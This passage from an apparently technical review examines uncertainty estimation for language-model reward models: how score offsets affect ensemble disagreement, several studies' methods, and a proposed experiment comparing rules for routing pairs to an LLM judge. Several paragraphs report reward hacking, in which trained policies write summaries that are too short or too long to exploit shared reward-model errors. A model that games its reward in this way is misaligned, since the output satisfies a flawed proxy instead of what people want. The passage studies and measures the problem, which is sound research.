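Removing the offset doesn't guarantee a good uncertainty estimate. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles of pointwise models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They measured disagreement between the models as the variance of the predicted preference probabilities, so the offset cancelled. For each new label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one where the models disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

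They also tried Thompson sampling, which picks one model from the ensemble at random and selects the comparison that model gives the highest reward. This did no better. As described, the rule compares scores for different posts, so the offset could affect its choices, but the offset can't explain why the variance rule also failed.

To see whether the estimates themselves were poor, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with samples from a trained model whose probabilities they knew, so that they could measure the exact error in each prediction. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance was at most 0.36. This correlation isn't comparable with the −0.21 and −0.23 for the pairwise model, because a known probability is a much less noisy standard than a single right or wrong label.

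Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained network. *Helping or Herding?* tested this in 2023 by pretraining five networks from scratch with different random seeds and training five reward models from each. On familiar data, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy. But when two models from different pretrained networks each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. An offset can't cause that disagreement, because it doesn't change which answer scores highest.

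Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles with shared pretraining, and both worked better than a single reward model, but neither stopped reward hacking. Language models trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, because all the reward models made the same mistakes. The study centred the scores, but centring can't correct an error that all the models share.

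Coste and colleagues used raw, uncentred scores, but their PPO results add to the evidence that offsets didn't cause all of the spread in those scores. When the language model trained on the ensemble's average score, the variance between reward models nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. When the reward included a variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20 per cent with noisy labels. Changing the answers can't change the variance of a prompt's offset, so the increase must come from disagreement about how the new answers compare with the old ones.

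In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use a different measure of uncertainty. Their model predicts a normal distribution of rewards for each answer, and an answer's uncertainty is the average overlap between its distribution and those of other answers, including answers to other prompts. This measure depends on the offset. For example, if answers to two different prompts have identical distributions with a standard deviation of 1, their overlap is 1. Adding an offset of 3 to the rewards of all answers to one prompt reduces that overlap to 0.32 without changing any predicted preference.

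The measure still gave sensible results in tests, where it was 48 to 110 per cent higher on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, than on familiar chat. In PPO training, penalising uncertain answers delayed reward hacking from about 1,500 steps to about 3,000. A penalty based on the spread of single scores across a five-model ensemble delayed it only slightly. The offsets may have been small, or the penalty may have helped for other reasons.

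*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) avoids the offset problem by training on absolute ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. It measures epistemic uncertainty as the largest gap between the scores of three models. Because the ratings fix the offset, a large gap indicates disagreement about the answer.

| Study | How it measures uncertainty | Does the offset affect it? |
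|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Variance of preference probabilities | No, but it can affect their Thompson sampling |
| Coste and colleagues | Variance or minimum of raw scores | Yes |
| *Helping or Herding?* | Spread or order of centred scores | Less, because training pulls it towards zero |
| Sun and colleagues | Overlap with rewards for other answers | Yes |
| Lou and colleagues | Gaps between scores learned from ratings | No, because ratings fix it |

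### The missing comparison

Xu and colleagues found that routing by their uncertainty estimate works better than random routing, the only other rule they tested. This doesn't show that a pairwise model was necessary. A pointwise ensemble that subtracts scores before measuring the spread also avoids the offset problem, and it might route just as well. *RewardUQ* doesn't compare the two approaches because it tests no pairwise model.

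The closest pointwise equivalent would use the same base model, training pairs and Gaussian-process layer, but read each answer separately. Its features for a pair would be

φ(h(x, y1)) − φ(h(x, y2)),

and the formulas for C and u would stay the same. The offset would cancel. This model would differ from the pairwise one only in whether the network reads the two answers together.

The two models could still rank pairs by uncertainty very differently. When neither answer resembles anything in the training data, the pairwise model starts with a logit variance of about 1,000 however alike the answers are, while the pointwise model's variance depends on the distance between their hidden states. The pointwise variance is about 10 if the hidden states are 0.1 apart and about 1,980 if they are 3 apart. For two nearly identical proofs, the pairwise model would therefore give a much higher uncertainty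 than the pointwise one.

It isn't obvious which model's uncertainty is better for routing. The pairwise model's uncertainty is a useful warning when two proofs differ only in one wrong step, but sending them to the judge is a waste when they differ only in a comma. The pointwise model can still pick the wrong winner when its standard deviation is small, because its predicted difference may be even smaller. A fair test would therefore rank the pairs once by the standard deviation and once by the size of the predicted difference divided by the standard deviation.

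The experiment should compare at least five routing rules:

- the pairwise model's u;
- the same layer applied to a pointwise model's feature differences;
- the spread of reward differences in a pointwise ensemble;
- the spread of single scores in that ensemble, with the offset left in;
- the closeness of the pairwise model's prediction to even odds, which needs no uncertainty layer at all.

Most of this would take little computation because Xu and colleagues already have DeepSeek-R1's verdict on every pair in both benchmarks. Testing another rule means sorting the same pairs in a different order. One could use the pairwise model's predictions throughout and change only the rule for choosing which ones the judge replaces, to separate the quality of the uncertainty from the accuracy of the reward model. A second version would use each reward model's own predictions, as in practice.

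Good rules may differ only slightly in accuracy. Suppose two rules lead to different outcomes on 5 per cent of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then about 0.4 percentage points. RM-Bench has four times as many pairs, but nine come from each prompt. If results for the same prompt were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, so a difference of 1 point could easily be due to chance. Training each reward model with several random seeds would show whether an advantage persists across training runs.

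If routing by pointwise differences works as well as routing with the pairwise model, then the offset was the only problem and subtraction removes it. Developers could then keep the pointwise model, which needs less compute. If the pairwise model does clearly better, that would suggest that reading both answers together improves the uncertainty estimate itself. Results for the rule based on single scores would show how much the offset hurts routing in practice, which might be only a little. And if closeness to even odds works as well as the other measures, the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters less for routing than Xu and colleagues assume.

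A dataset with many annotators per pair would test that distinction directly. A good epistemic estimate should be high on pairs where annotators agree but the reward model is wrong, and low on familiar pairs where annotators split evenly. Selecting pairs whose predicted preference is close to even odds would instead send many of the split pairs to the judge.
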